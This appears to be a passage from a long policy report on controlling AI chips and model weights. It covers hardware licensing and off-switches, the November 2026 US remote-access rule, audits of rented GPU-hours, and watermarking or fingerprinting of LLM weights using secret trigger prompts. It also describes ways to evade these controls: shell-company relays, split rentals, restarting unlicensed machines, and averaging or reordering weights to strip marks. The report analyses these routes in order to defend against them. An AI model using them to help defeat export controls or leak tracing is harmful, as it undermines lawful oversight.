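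An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. For 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, that would take more than 50 million precise alterations. A design flaw common to all the blocks would be much easier to exploit, so Petrie suggests using several different designs on each chip.

### What exists in 2026

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) found that leading chips already had much of what licensing requires, but that commercial versions of these features were not built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. It proposed starting with firmware licences on exports to places with a high risk of diversion, then making chips show signs of tampering, and finally making them resist tampering.

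Progress on chip licensing has been slow. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version would take six. In April 2026, Ansari still classified on-chip metering, hardware licensing and off-switches as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. The difficulty may be as much commercial as technical. Secure boot prevents outsiders from running their own firmware on an H100, so only Nvidia could build and test Petrie's scheme on that chip, and Nvidia opposes the idea.

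Even if development began at the end of 2026, most AI chips would not have the protection until sometime between 2032 and 2034. Ansari cites an estimate that new hardware would take four years to become widespread after its development.

### Paid features and licence servers

Chipmakers have already sold permission to use parts of a chip. According to Intel, its On Demand service let owners of certain server processors activate built-in features after buying the processors, such as accelerators for encryption and for moving data. Owners could do this for a single payment or through hardware providers that charged by use. The RAND report cited On Demand as a commercially viable precedent for its own licensing scheme.

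Intel has since apparently abandoned its pay-as-you-go chip licensing. The company archived the supporting code in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. Customers had objected to paying again for circuits they already owned. Intel drew the same objection some 15 years earlier, when it sold codes that unlocked extra memory and processing features on a single cheap processor, according to TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement*.

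Byrne, in *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It*, predicted that paperwork would hurt On Demand more than anger would. Small buyers would not want to administer the licences, while large buyers could manage them but did not need the upgrades. Export licensing would impose the same administrative burden, which would be heaviest for a university with 16 GPUs. But the incentive is different, because a customer might accept some inconvenience to get chips that the US government would otherwise not let it buy.

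Nvidia's virtual GPU software lets several users share one GPU, and each user's virtual machine must get a licence from a server. According to Nvidia, an unlicensed machine starts at full capability and begins to slow down after 20 minutes. After 24 hours, graphics drop to three frames per second and CUDA, the software that AI programs use to run on the GPU, stops working. The limits disappear once the machine gets a licence, according to Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference*.

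This system is designed for paying customers, so it allows some use without a licence. The time limits on that use run from start-up, so someone could keep using an unlicensed machine at full speed by restarting it every 20 minutes. An export-control scheme would have to block all use until the chip received a licence.

Paying customers have still lost access. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU License Server Release Notes* record a fault in a 2019 version that prevented machines from obtaining or renewing licences. NVIDIA's *Licensing Issues* describes more recent trouble for customers who renewed on the last day of a subscription or ran new drivers with an old licence server.

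Nvidia has also tried to restrict what hostile owners do with its chips. In 2021 it began selling gaming cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model of card, and in 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that defeated it on nearly all the others. Petrie notes that a licence check would be simpler because the chip would not have to recognise the kind of work it was doing. However, one mistaken release by the chipmaker could also defeat a licence check.

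### Stolen keys, outages and chips already sold

Anyone who steals the regulator's signing key can issue unlimited valid licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) identifies forged licences as a major risk for this reason. Petrie suggests storing the key in secure hardware, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several authorities to sign each licence. If any two of three authorities had to sign, a thief would need two keys, and honest users could still get licences if one key were lost. If all three had to sign, a thief would need all three keys, but any one authority could shut down every chip by refusing to sign.

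Recovering from a key theft depends on where the chip stores the matching public key. In the 2024 design, the public key is part of the firmware, so the chipmaker can replace it in an update, but a smuggler with the stolen key has no reason to install one. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can change it on a finished chip. FlexHEG would handle theft better because its chips could refuse to work unless their owners updated the firmware regularly, for example every three months. Every working chip would then receive a new key within that time, unless the thief had also stolen the key that signs firmware.

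A smuggler may be able to keep diverted chips running without stealing a key or reusing a licence. Suppose a shell company in Malaysia has shipped its GPUs to Shenzhen. It can keep requesting licences in its own name and relay both the licences and the chips' signed reports over the internet. The licences are genuine and the right chips use them, so licensing works against diversion only if the regulator can detect the diversion another way, such as by an inspection or a timed location check. Licensing also doesn't stop a Chinese customer from renting chips that stay in Malaysia.

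Outages are the main danger for honest users. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection, and emergency delivery by satellite or physical storage device. These measures help less with the 2025 design if the power also fails, because every security block restarts with an allowance of zero and a new random number, which makes any licence issued earlier useless. The firmware design can store licences for later, so users can keep working longer through an outage, but a thief also gets more computing time.

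The security blocks would also put a heavy load on the licence service. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing key, all of those chips would stop permanently, so the authority would need well-protected backups in several places.

Chips already sold are the hardest problem. A government could order owners to install licensing firmware, or the chipmaker could make it a condition of the warranty. Petrie also suggests making future purchases easier to approve for owners who install it. None of these measures would persuade someone whose chips are already in China illegally to install the firmware, and rollback protection works only after the owner has done so. Licensing would therefore not restrict the hundreds of thousands of chips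 smuggled by the end of 2025. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will keep running for years with limited guarantees or none.

### The dispute over an off-switch

The main argument for licensing is that it would make smuggled chips less valuable. A buyer who thought a chip had an even chance of stopping within two weeks would pay little more than half the price of one sure to keep working. Licensing doesn't have to be unbreakable to have this effect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues that periodic authorisation would reduce the number of working smuggled chips but would not replace export controls. Licensing would also discourage ordinary theft, such as the disappearance of the servers bound for Texas.

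Supporters hope licensing would let Washington relax some of its controls. CNAS (2024) proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt chips that have them from new restrictions. This would give chipmakers a reason to pay for research on those features. The promised exemption might not reassure them much, though, since a later administration could withdraw it.

Nvidia rejects the idea of chips that need permission to run. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), the company's chief security officer, David Reber, argues that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure and would help hackers. He cites the Clipper Chip, in which researchers found fundamental flaws, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He accepts features such as remote wiping on phones because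 they are optional and the user controls them.

Part of this argument does not apply to the licensing proposals. Reber mostly criticises controls that work without the user's knowledge, whereas the licensing proposals would be public, and FlexHEG's designers want the whole system to be open to inspection. His list of users at risk, from hospital scanners to game consoles, also goes well beyond the data-centre chips that CNAS has in mind. But his warning about a single point of failure applies to an open system as well. An enemy who took control of the licence service, or kept it offline for long enough, could stop every chip that depended on it. A quorum of signing authorities would protect against a stolen key but not against a long outage.

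The prospect of a remote off switch has already begun to damage trust, although nobody has built one. When China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about location tracking in July 2025, it also said that American AI experts had revealed remote shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips, according to *Nvidia warns of disaster*. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states would not accept another country being able to turn off their computers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes licensing as a "pause button" for AI development, so a foreign buyer has reason to think that it would be used for more than preventing smuggling.

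FlexHEG's designers suggest two ways to limit this power. Several governments could share control of the licences, so that no single government could withhold them. When a licence expired, chips could also fall back to a basic set of permitted uses, such as working in small groups. A hospital could then keep its server running through a dispute or an outage. But a smuggler could also use or sell diverted chips for small jobs, such as answering users' questions with a finished model, which often needs only one server.

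Representative Bill Foster proposed a much stricter rule in May 2025, when he said he would introduce a bill directing the Commerce Department to require location tracking and to stop chips from booting without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act that followed does not require an off-switch. A ban on booting would have made inspections harder, because a chip that can't boot can't sign a random number, so an inspector could not distinguish it from a dummy. A chip slowed to 1 percent of its normal speed could still sign the number.

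Nvidia's November 2026 safeguards don't include an off-switch either. If Nvidia learns from Fleet Intelligence or a site visit that a customer has diverted chips, it can refuse to sell that customer more chips, but the diverted ones will keep working.

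## Tracking rented computing time

A chip can stay in its approved building in Johor and pass every location check while its user changes from a Malaysian bank to a company in Shenzhen. To detect the change, an inspector has to follow accounts and payments instead of hardware, and most of the evidence comes from the companies that rent out the chips.

### From the chip's owner to the user

Suppose a company in Johor owns 1,000 H100s and leases them all to a cloud firm. The cloud firm rents 300 to a reseller, who rents 100 of those to the company that runs the jobs. Five kinds of record can tie that company to the GPUs it uses:

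| Record | What it connects | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A company and a number of GPUs or hours | The company may be renting for someone else |
| Identity check | A company and its owners | Owners can use stand-ins, or sell the company later |
| Access credential (a password or cryptographic key) | An account and its logins | Several people can share it |
| Usage meter | An account and the GPUs it occupied | The operator runs the meter and can edit the log |
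| Invoice and payment | An amount of use and a bank account | Someone else may pay, and free credits leave no payment |

Tracking usually fails at the reseller. If the reseller rents whole servers, the cloud firm's meter shows only that the reseller has 300 GPUs, and only the reseller knows who logs in. The cloud firm's contract should therefore require the reseller to keep all five records, hand them over on request and impose the same terms on its own customers.

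Identity checks can have the same gap. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would require American cloud firms to collect customers' details and verify the identity of foreign customers. It defines a customer as anyone who contracts with the provider to create or maintain an account. In the Johor example, the company running the jobs has no contract with the cloud firm, so a check of direct customers alone would miss it.

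A signed promise from the customer isn't enough either. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) warns that US authorities are unlikely to accept such a promise where the circumstances suggest diversion, and recommends examining financing, intermediaries and how a data centre allocates its computing power. A cloud firm should at least find out who ultimately owns the customer, who pays, who will log in and what they will run. It should also check whether the order makes sense for that customer. At $2 per GPU-hour, running 1,000 GPUs for a 30-day month costs $1.44 million, a large expense for a company with six employees and no product.

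### Reconciling the hours

An inspector can compare the hours that a site's GPUs could have worked with the hours that its records explain:

1. Count the GPUs from the custody record and their signed answers, not from the billing system, and multiply by the hours in the period.
2. Get the log of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to GPUs, and add up the hours for each account.
3. Match each account to a contract and an identity check. Count a reseller's hours as explained only if its own records name the users.
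4. Add up the idle hours and compare them with power readings.
5. Check the totals against invoices and payments.
6. Subtract the explained and idle hours from the supply, and investigate the rest.

A site with 1,000 GPUs supplies 720,000 GPU-hours over a 30-day month (720 hours). If named customers account for 600,000 and idle time for 50,000, then 70,000 are unexplained. That could be about 97 GPUs running all month or someone using all 1,000 for 70 hours, so the inspector needs the hourly log as well as the monthly total.

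Many gaps have innocent causes. Suppose 100 of the GPUs arrived ten days into the month, so 24,000 of the missing hours were never available. Repairs recorded in tickets account for another 12,000, and the operator's engineers used 9,000 for testing. That leaves 25,000 hours, or about 35 GPUs running all month. The inspector should then look for free trials, missing logs and jobs that ran past midnight on the last day and were billed the next month. Shared GPUs can make the gap look too small. An operator can divide an H100 among up to seven customers, and a log that counts each part as a whole GPU overstates the explained hours.

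Reservations can also cause errors. A customer who reserves 100 GPUs for the month but uses them half the time has bought 72,000 GPU-hours and used 36,000. If the inspector takes sold hours from the invoices and idle hours from the scheduler, they will count the 36,000 unused hours twice, which could conceal a real gap.

A dishonest operator could report the 70,000 hours as idle. A busy H100 draws perhaps 600 watts more than an idle one, so the false entry would leave about 42 megawatt-hours of electricity unexplained. That is 4 or 5 percent of the roughly 940 megawatt-hours the whole site would use at full load, and ordinary differences between jobs could hide a discrepancy of that size. Power readings from each GPU, which Fleet Intelligence collects, would be more precise, but they come from software on the operator's own servers. If chipmakers built signed on-chip meters, those readings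 would be harder to falsify.

Governments could run a rough version of this check from outside. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a site imported 10,000 GPUs but used only enough electricity for 5,000, the government could ask its operator to explain the difference.

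### Shell customers

Reconciliation doesn't work against a shell customer. If a Singapore company with genuine registration papers rents the 97 GPUs and pays its bills, the unexplained total falls to zero, even if everyone who logs in works for its parent in Shenzhen. The Chinese engineers who took hard drives to Malaysia worked for a company that had earlier rented through a Singapore subsidiary, so those rented hours would have had a named customer.

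The customer can also be a real business that trains a model for a Chinese client and sends over the finished weights, so nobody in China needs to log in.

An inspector cannot find such customers from their rented hours alone. Login addresses are weak evidence, because a virtual private network can make a user in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. Ownership and payment records are better evidence, particularly if several supposedly unrelated customers share a director, paying bank account or administrator. Even these records can look legitimate if the shell company's owner is a willing stand-in with their own money.

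### The November 2026 rule

For years, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat renting out computing power as an export, a position it took in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2025, BIS guidance listed cloud firms training models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. When the US began licensing sales of H200 chips to China in January 2026, one condition was that the buyer have "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register (2026).

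The rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent anyone from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" to companies from Macau or 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

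Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 peaks at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that it takes 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s to exceed the threshold.

The threshold applies to computing speed, not the total number of operations. A customer that rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds it, while one that rents 757 for a year does not. At 40 percent use, those 757 would perform about 9.4 × 10^24 16-bit operations in the year, just under the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. An H100 does 8-bit calculations twice as fast, so with those the total would be about 1.9 × 10^25, well over the Act's threshold.

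Capacity at "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads, is added together. Law firms' summaries differ on whether separate Chinese customers' use is also added together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing power for "a" restricted company, while WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to such companies' access at a site. An operator with two Chinese customers using 400 H100s each would be wise to assume it is over the limit.

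Suppliers must now investigate their customers' customers. BIS expects them to obtain the data centre's identity checks on its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. "Knowledge" also includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026), so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

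A change of customer can trigger the rule even if no chip moves. BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs permission even for chips that it installed earlier. Operators that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers customers who train or supply models for restricted companies, as well as access through intermediaries. The rule therefore covers contract training, but enforcing it still depends on someone discovering the arrangement.

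BIS also maintains that an October 2023 rule already required a licence to export chips to a data centre where a Chinese company had remote use of more than 50 percent of the computing power. It tells companies that broke this rule to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* objects that the 2023 text did not expressly cover rentals and that BIS is in effect making the ban retroactive.

### What remains lawful

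Under the new rule, a Chinese company may still rent up to 757 H100s at a foreign site without a licence if it isn't the site's main user. It may rent more for a "commercial recommender system" if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Such a system ranks or suggests products or content, and must not generate new content.

The new rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Texas without a licence under this rule, but would need one to rent them in Johor. Separate controls, such as those on military uses, still apply. The threshold is the same for foreign data centres owned by US companies. US-owned companies are exempt only from the separate licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries.

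### Nvidia's condition on new contracts

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia's sales staff began telling cloud firms that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. The condition reportedly applies worldwide, but only to new contracts, and Nvidia doesn't appear to have put it in writing. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report to the news agency AFP, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*.

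Accounts differ on what the 51 percent measures. TechRadar mentions revenue, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* mentions services. Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, cites a CNBC report of a similar limit of 50 percent of a customer's GPUs. These measures can give different percentages for the same firm. If a cloud firm rents 450 GPUs to Chinese customers at $3 an hour and 550 to others at $2, Chinese customers use 45 percent of the GPUs but provide 55 percent of the revenue.

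Nvidia's cap also gives different results from the government's tests. In the following examples, one Chinese company is the site's only Chinese customer, and shares are of GPUs:

| H100s at the site | Rented to the Chinese company | New threshold | Older 50 percent test | Nvidia's cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | Below | Below | Within |
| 1,000 | 600 | Below | Above | Exceeds |
| 10,000 | 900 | Above | Below | Within |
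| 10,000 | 6,000 | Above | Above | Exceeds |

For large sites, Nvidia's cap is much looser than the new rule. Since the rule appeared, chip sellers have reportedly told neoclouds to drop Chinese customers entirely if they want to keep buying chips. This is stricter than the law requires, but it spares the sellers from checking how many GPUs each customer uses.

### Bills in Congress

The new rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control remote access. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it has stalled in the Senate. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.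 BIS's power over chip shipments is well established, so a challenge would more likely target its attempt to regulate the rental service itself.

The AI Overwatch Act may settle part of this question. As introduced in the House, it would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip export licences. Eastland reports that the version set to go into the annual defence bill also has provisions to stop Chinese AI firms from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres, but negotiators had not yet released the final text.

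Nvidia has said it will follow the Commerce Department's rule and supports legislation to authorise it, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership*. It has also warned customers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose cloud firms and their clients to legal action.

### The case for and against tighter limits

Supporters of tighter limits argue that a ban on buying chips achieves little if the same company can rent them. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer defended the November rule as a way to block indirect access through smuggling or renting. The argument is strongest for training, because a company that trains a model on rented chips can keep the weights after the rental ends.

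A Chinese company could also evade the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators for separate jobs, and no operator would know about the other nine. Detecting this would require operators to report large rentals to a common authority, which would hold commercially sensitive information about most of the industry.

Cloud firms object mainly to the lost business. A Singapore provider told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough customers outside China and the United States, and that Nvidia's cap would "definitely hurt business" if strictly enforced. Nvidia argues that if the world's clouds run on foreign chips, foreign companies will also build the models and applications that run on them. Blaze Media's opinion column *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026) accepts that the loophole is real but argues that the Remote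 Access Security Act is too broad. It says Congress should distinguish a massive training run from ordinary use of a finished model.

Tighter limits could also increase smuggling, since Chinese companies that can't rent chips have more reason to buy them illegally. A rack of B300s that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026, before the new rule. Renting a chip leaves records, and the operator can cut off the customer, but neither safeguard applies to a smuggled chip in Shenzhen. This is a good reason to allow small, well-documented rentals, though it only weakly supports allowing large training runs.

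## Marking each recipient's copy of the weights

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-weight language model called "Miqu" on the forum 4chan. The Decoder reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest open model from the developer Mistral, in most early tests. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that Miqu was an old Mistral model based on Meta's Llama 2. In a post quoted by Dataconomy (2024), he wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy. Mensch did not explain how the watermark worked or say whether it had led Mistral to the customer.

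Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, recall that Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers and the weights appeared on BitTorrent within days. If every recipient gets an identical file, the producer can't tell from a leaked copy whose it was. A recipient watermark makes each copy slightly different, and the producer records who got which version. Unlike encrypting the weights, watermarking them does not help prevent a leak.

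Many papers call such a mark a fingerprint. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, found the same technique under both names, so it is better to compare methods by what they do to the weights than by name.

A recipient watermark identifies which customer's copy leaked, but not who leaked it. The customer may have had a careless contractor or been hacked. The producer also knows every mark and could leak a customer's copy itself. If the producer deposits a hash of each mark with a third party before delivery, it can't reassign marks afterwards, but the customer still has to trust it not to plant the customer's mark in a leaked copy.

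### Three ways to make copies differ

A producer can mark each copy of a model by rearranging its weights in a way that doesn't change what the model does. In a layer with 128 channels, each of which passes a number to the next layer, the producer can shuffle the channels as long as it shuffles the matching weights in the next layer the same way. In many layers it can also double the weights leading into a channel and halve those leading out. There are about 4 × 10^215 ways to order 128 channels, so the channel order in this one layer could hold a 716-bit mark. Marking each new copy only requires rewriting the file. But because the outputs stay the same, no query can reveal the mark, so the checker must obtain the leaked weights.

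A recipient can also erase the mark as easily as it was made, by reordering the channels again. In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) rate an earlier scheme of this kind, by Pierre Fernandez and colleagues, as robust to fine-tuning and quantisation but not to reordering or collusion.

Guo and colleagues' method instead changes a few weights in the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). The producer picks 50 places in the table for each customer and solves a set of equations to find new values for them. When the producer later applies that customer's secret key, multiplying the marked values by a quantity computed from the model's attention layers should give roughly zero. Reordering or rescaling the attention weights doesn't change that quantity, so the methods that erase an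 ordering-based mark don't erase this one.

To check a leaked copy, the producer compares the result for the real key with the results for many random keys. Suppose a place counts as a match if the real key ranks in the best 10 percent, and the producer requires 30 matches out of 50. If the places are independent, an unrelated model would pass with a probability of about 6 × 10^-18. Marking each copy takes some arithmetic but no training. The producer can choose a different set of places for each customer, so it won't run out of marks. As before, checking requires the leaked weights and the originals for comparison. Guo and colleagues report that the mark withstood every attack they tried on three models with 2 to 8 billion weights.

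Neither method works against someone who hides a stolen model behind a paid service. In that case, the producer can fine-tune each copy on secret pairs of prompts and answers, then send the prompts to the suspect service and count how many of the expected answers come back. The prompts should look like ordinary questions, or the service could filter them out. The answers have to be unusual enough that other models rarely give them, but teaching a model many such answers damages it.

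*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) introduces perinucleus sampling, a compromise that produces sensible but uncommon answers, such as "Deutsch" instead of "German" for the official language of Germany. For each prompt, the producer ranks the model's possible next tokens from most to least likely and excludes the top ones that together make up 80 percent of the probability. It then picks the answer at random from the next three. On average, the unmarked model gives the chosen answer 1.4 percent of the time.

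With this method, Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 pairs into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of quality. An earlier method that paired natural-sounding prompts with random answers did noticeable damage beyond 256. They also bound the chance that an unrelated model passes the test. If the producer checks M pairs, picks each answer from k candidates and requires more than m correct answers, that chance is at most

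exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

If k = 3 and half the answers must be correct, the limit is 0.4 percent for 100 pairs and about 2 × 10^-25 for 1,024. These figures are cautious because they allow for a model that gives each expected answer one time in three. The drawback is that every recipient with a different set of pairs needs a separate fine-tuning run.

### Marking copies without retraining

PPMoE, a method by Liu, Shin and Wang, avoids those separate runs. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised parts called experts. The producer writes each customer's identity as a string of digits, such as 31020501, and trains one adapter (a small set of changes to the weights) for every possible digit in every position. Eight positions, with six possible digits per position, require 48 adapters, which can be combined in about 1.7 million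 ways. To make a customer's copy, the producer merges that customer's eight adapters into the weights.

Each position also has a secret trigger, a string that no normal user would type. When the trigger appears, the merged adapter biases the router towards the group of experts that represents the digit. Without a trigger, the routing is meant to stay unchanged.

On five models, Liu, Shin and Wang identified the right customer up to 100 percent of the time from the weights and at least 98.8 percent of the time from queries. The query test needs next-token probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal. An error rate of up to 1.2 percent is also too high to justify accusing a customer, unless the errors are cases where the test names no one. Liu, Shin and Wang recommend queries mainly for a preliminary review, with the weights as the main evidence. A producer with 1,000 customers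 should pick codes that differ from one another in several digits, so that misreading one digit doesn't identify the wrong customer.

*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to put a 48-bit mark in every picture an image generator makes. The method adds a small module to the decoder, the part of the model that produces the final image, and trains two small networks to turn any 48-bit mark into settings for that module. Making a copy for a new customer then requires only new settings. The checker needs only an image, not the weights or a secret prompt. About 99.5 percent of the bits are read correctly, and the method picked the right copy out of 10,000 almost every time.

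### How many matching bits are enough

Suppose a producer gives 1,000 recipients random 128-bit marks, reads the mark in a leaked copy and accuses anyone whose mark matches in at least 100 places. An innocent recipient's bits agree with the leaked ones by coin flip, so about 64 should match. The probability of 100 or more is the number of ways to get that many heads, divided by all possible outcomes:

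[C(128,100) + C(128,101) + … + C(128,128)] / 2^128 ≈ 5.5 × 10^-11

C(128,100) is the number of ways to choose 100 places out of 128. The first term is 4.0 × 10^-11, and each later term is less than a third of the one before. For all 1,000 recipients, the chance of at least one false match is about 1,000 times the chance for one recipient, or 5.5 × 10^-8 (one in 18 million).

This is ample for a single leaked file. But if a producer scans a million public models against all 1,000 marks, the chance of at least one false match rises to about 5 percent. The calculation also assumes that the bits are random and independent, which the producer should test on models it knows are unrelated.

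A high threshold makes it easier for the guilty to escape, since fine-tuning or quantisation may flip some bits of the leaked copy:

| Matching bits required | Chance of accusing any of 1,000 innocent recipients | Chance of missing the leaker if each bit survives with 90% probability | The same, with 80% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 in 400 | Less than 1 in a billion | 0.3% |
| 100 | 1 in 18 million | 1 in 46,000 | 26% |
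| 110 | About 1 in 10^14 | 5% | 95% |

If the producer expects its weights to be heavily altered, it should use a longer mark rather than a lower threshold. A short mark leaves little margin for either false matches or missed ones. Fei and colleagues require at least 41 of 48 bits to match, and an unrelated image would meet that threshold for a given recipient with a probability of about 3 × 10^-7. With 10,000 recipients, the chance that an unrelated image matches at least one of them is about 0.3 percent.

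### When recipients combine their copies

Two customers who each hold a marked copy can average the weights. Averaging takes almost no compute, and the resulting model usually works as well as either original. Two random marks agree in about half their bits. The averaged model still gives the right bit where the marks agree, and gives one customer's bit or the other's more or less at random where they differ. Each customer's mark therefore matches about 75 percent of the bits read from the averaged model.

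Fei and colleagues measured this on their own method and four others. For two copies, the match fell to between 71 and 77 percent, and a test set to wrongly accept one image in 10,000 recognised a colluder only about half the time. Their figures for larger groups are close to what a majority vote on each bit would give:

| Copies averaged | Expected match with each colluder under a majority vote | Match that Fei and colleagues measured | Chance that a given colluder reaches 100 of 128 bits |
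|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 76% | 24% |
| 3 | 75% | 77% | 24% |
| 5 | 69% | 71% | 1% |
| 10 | 62% | 62% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 59% | 59% | Less than 0.001% |

(The last column applies the majority vote to the 128-bit example.)

Even ten colluders leave a trace, because each still matches about 62 percent of the mark's bits, compared with the 50 percent expected of an innocent recipient. In a 128-bit mark, the difference is only about 16 bits, and a few of 1,000 innocent recipients would match that many bits by chance. In a 10,000-bit mark, each colluder would match about 6,200 bits, while an innocent recipient would almost never match more than 5,250.

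A longer mark alone doesn't help against colluders who choose bits more cleverly. Suppose three of them can read their marks and, wherever the copies differ, use the bit that only one of them has. Each colluder's mark then matches the resulting mark in the quarter of places where all three agree and in a third of the others, for a total of exactly 50 percent, the same as an innocent recipient's.

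### Codes that withstand collusion

Dan Boneh and James Shaw set out the usual answer in the 1990s, for digital data in general. It depends on what they called the marking assumption, that colluders can change the mark only where their copies differ. If two copies carry 0110 and 0011, the colluders can see that the second and fourth bits differ and set them as they like. They cannot find the first and third, so every version they can make has the form 0?1?. A tracing code assigns the marks so that the unchanged bits, together with the colluders' choices for the others, still identify at least one colluder.

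The length of Boneh and Shaw's code grew with the fourth power of the number of colluders. In 2003 Gábor Tardos reduced this to the square and proved that no code could be shorter by more than a constant factor. In Tardos's code, the producer picks a secret bias p for each position, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient a 1 there with probability p. Most recipients then have the same bit in most positions, so colluders often can't detect a position. A rare bit in the colluders' copy is strong evidence against the few recipients who have it.

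In a common version of the scoring, a recipient whose bit matches the leaked copy's gains √((1 − q)/q) points, where q is the probability of that bit, and a recipient whose bit differs loses √(q/(1 − q)) points. If only 10 percent of recipients share the leaked copy's bit, those recipients gain 3 points each and everyone else loses a third of a point. On average, an innocent recipient's gains and losses cancel out.

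The square comes from comparing the two kinds of score. Over m positions, an innocent recipient's total averages zero and typically strays from it by about √m. The colluders' totals add up to about 0.64m between them, whichever bits they choose, so each of c colluders gets about 0.64m/c. For a colluder to stand out, 0.64m/c has to exceed some multiple z of √m, which means that

m > (zc/0.64)²

Doubling the number of colluders therefore quadruples the required code length. With five colluders and a one-in-a-million chance of accusing a given innocent recipient, z is about 4.75 and the formula gives roughly 1,400 bits.

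That is an approximation. Tardos's original proof is much more conservative, guaranteeing the result for a length of 100c² ln(1/ε), where ε is the chance of accusing a given innocent recipient. For five colluders and ε = 10^-6, this is 100 × 25 × 13.8, or about 35,000 bits. To keep the total risk for 1,000 recipients at one in a million, the producer would need ε = 10^-9 and about 52,000 bits. Later proofs reduced the factor of 100 to around 10 or less for large groups of colluders.

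Even 1,400 bits is far more than the 48 that Fei and colleagues put in an image. Secret pairs can carry a longer code, because each prompt can serve as one position in it. A harder problem is that the marking assumption may not hold for neural networks, since a merged network could give an answer that none of the colluders' copies would give.

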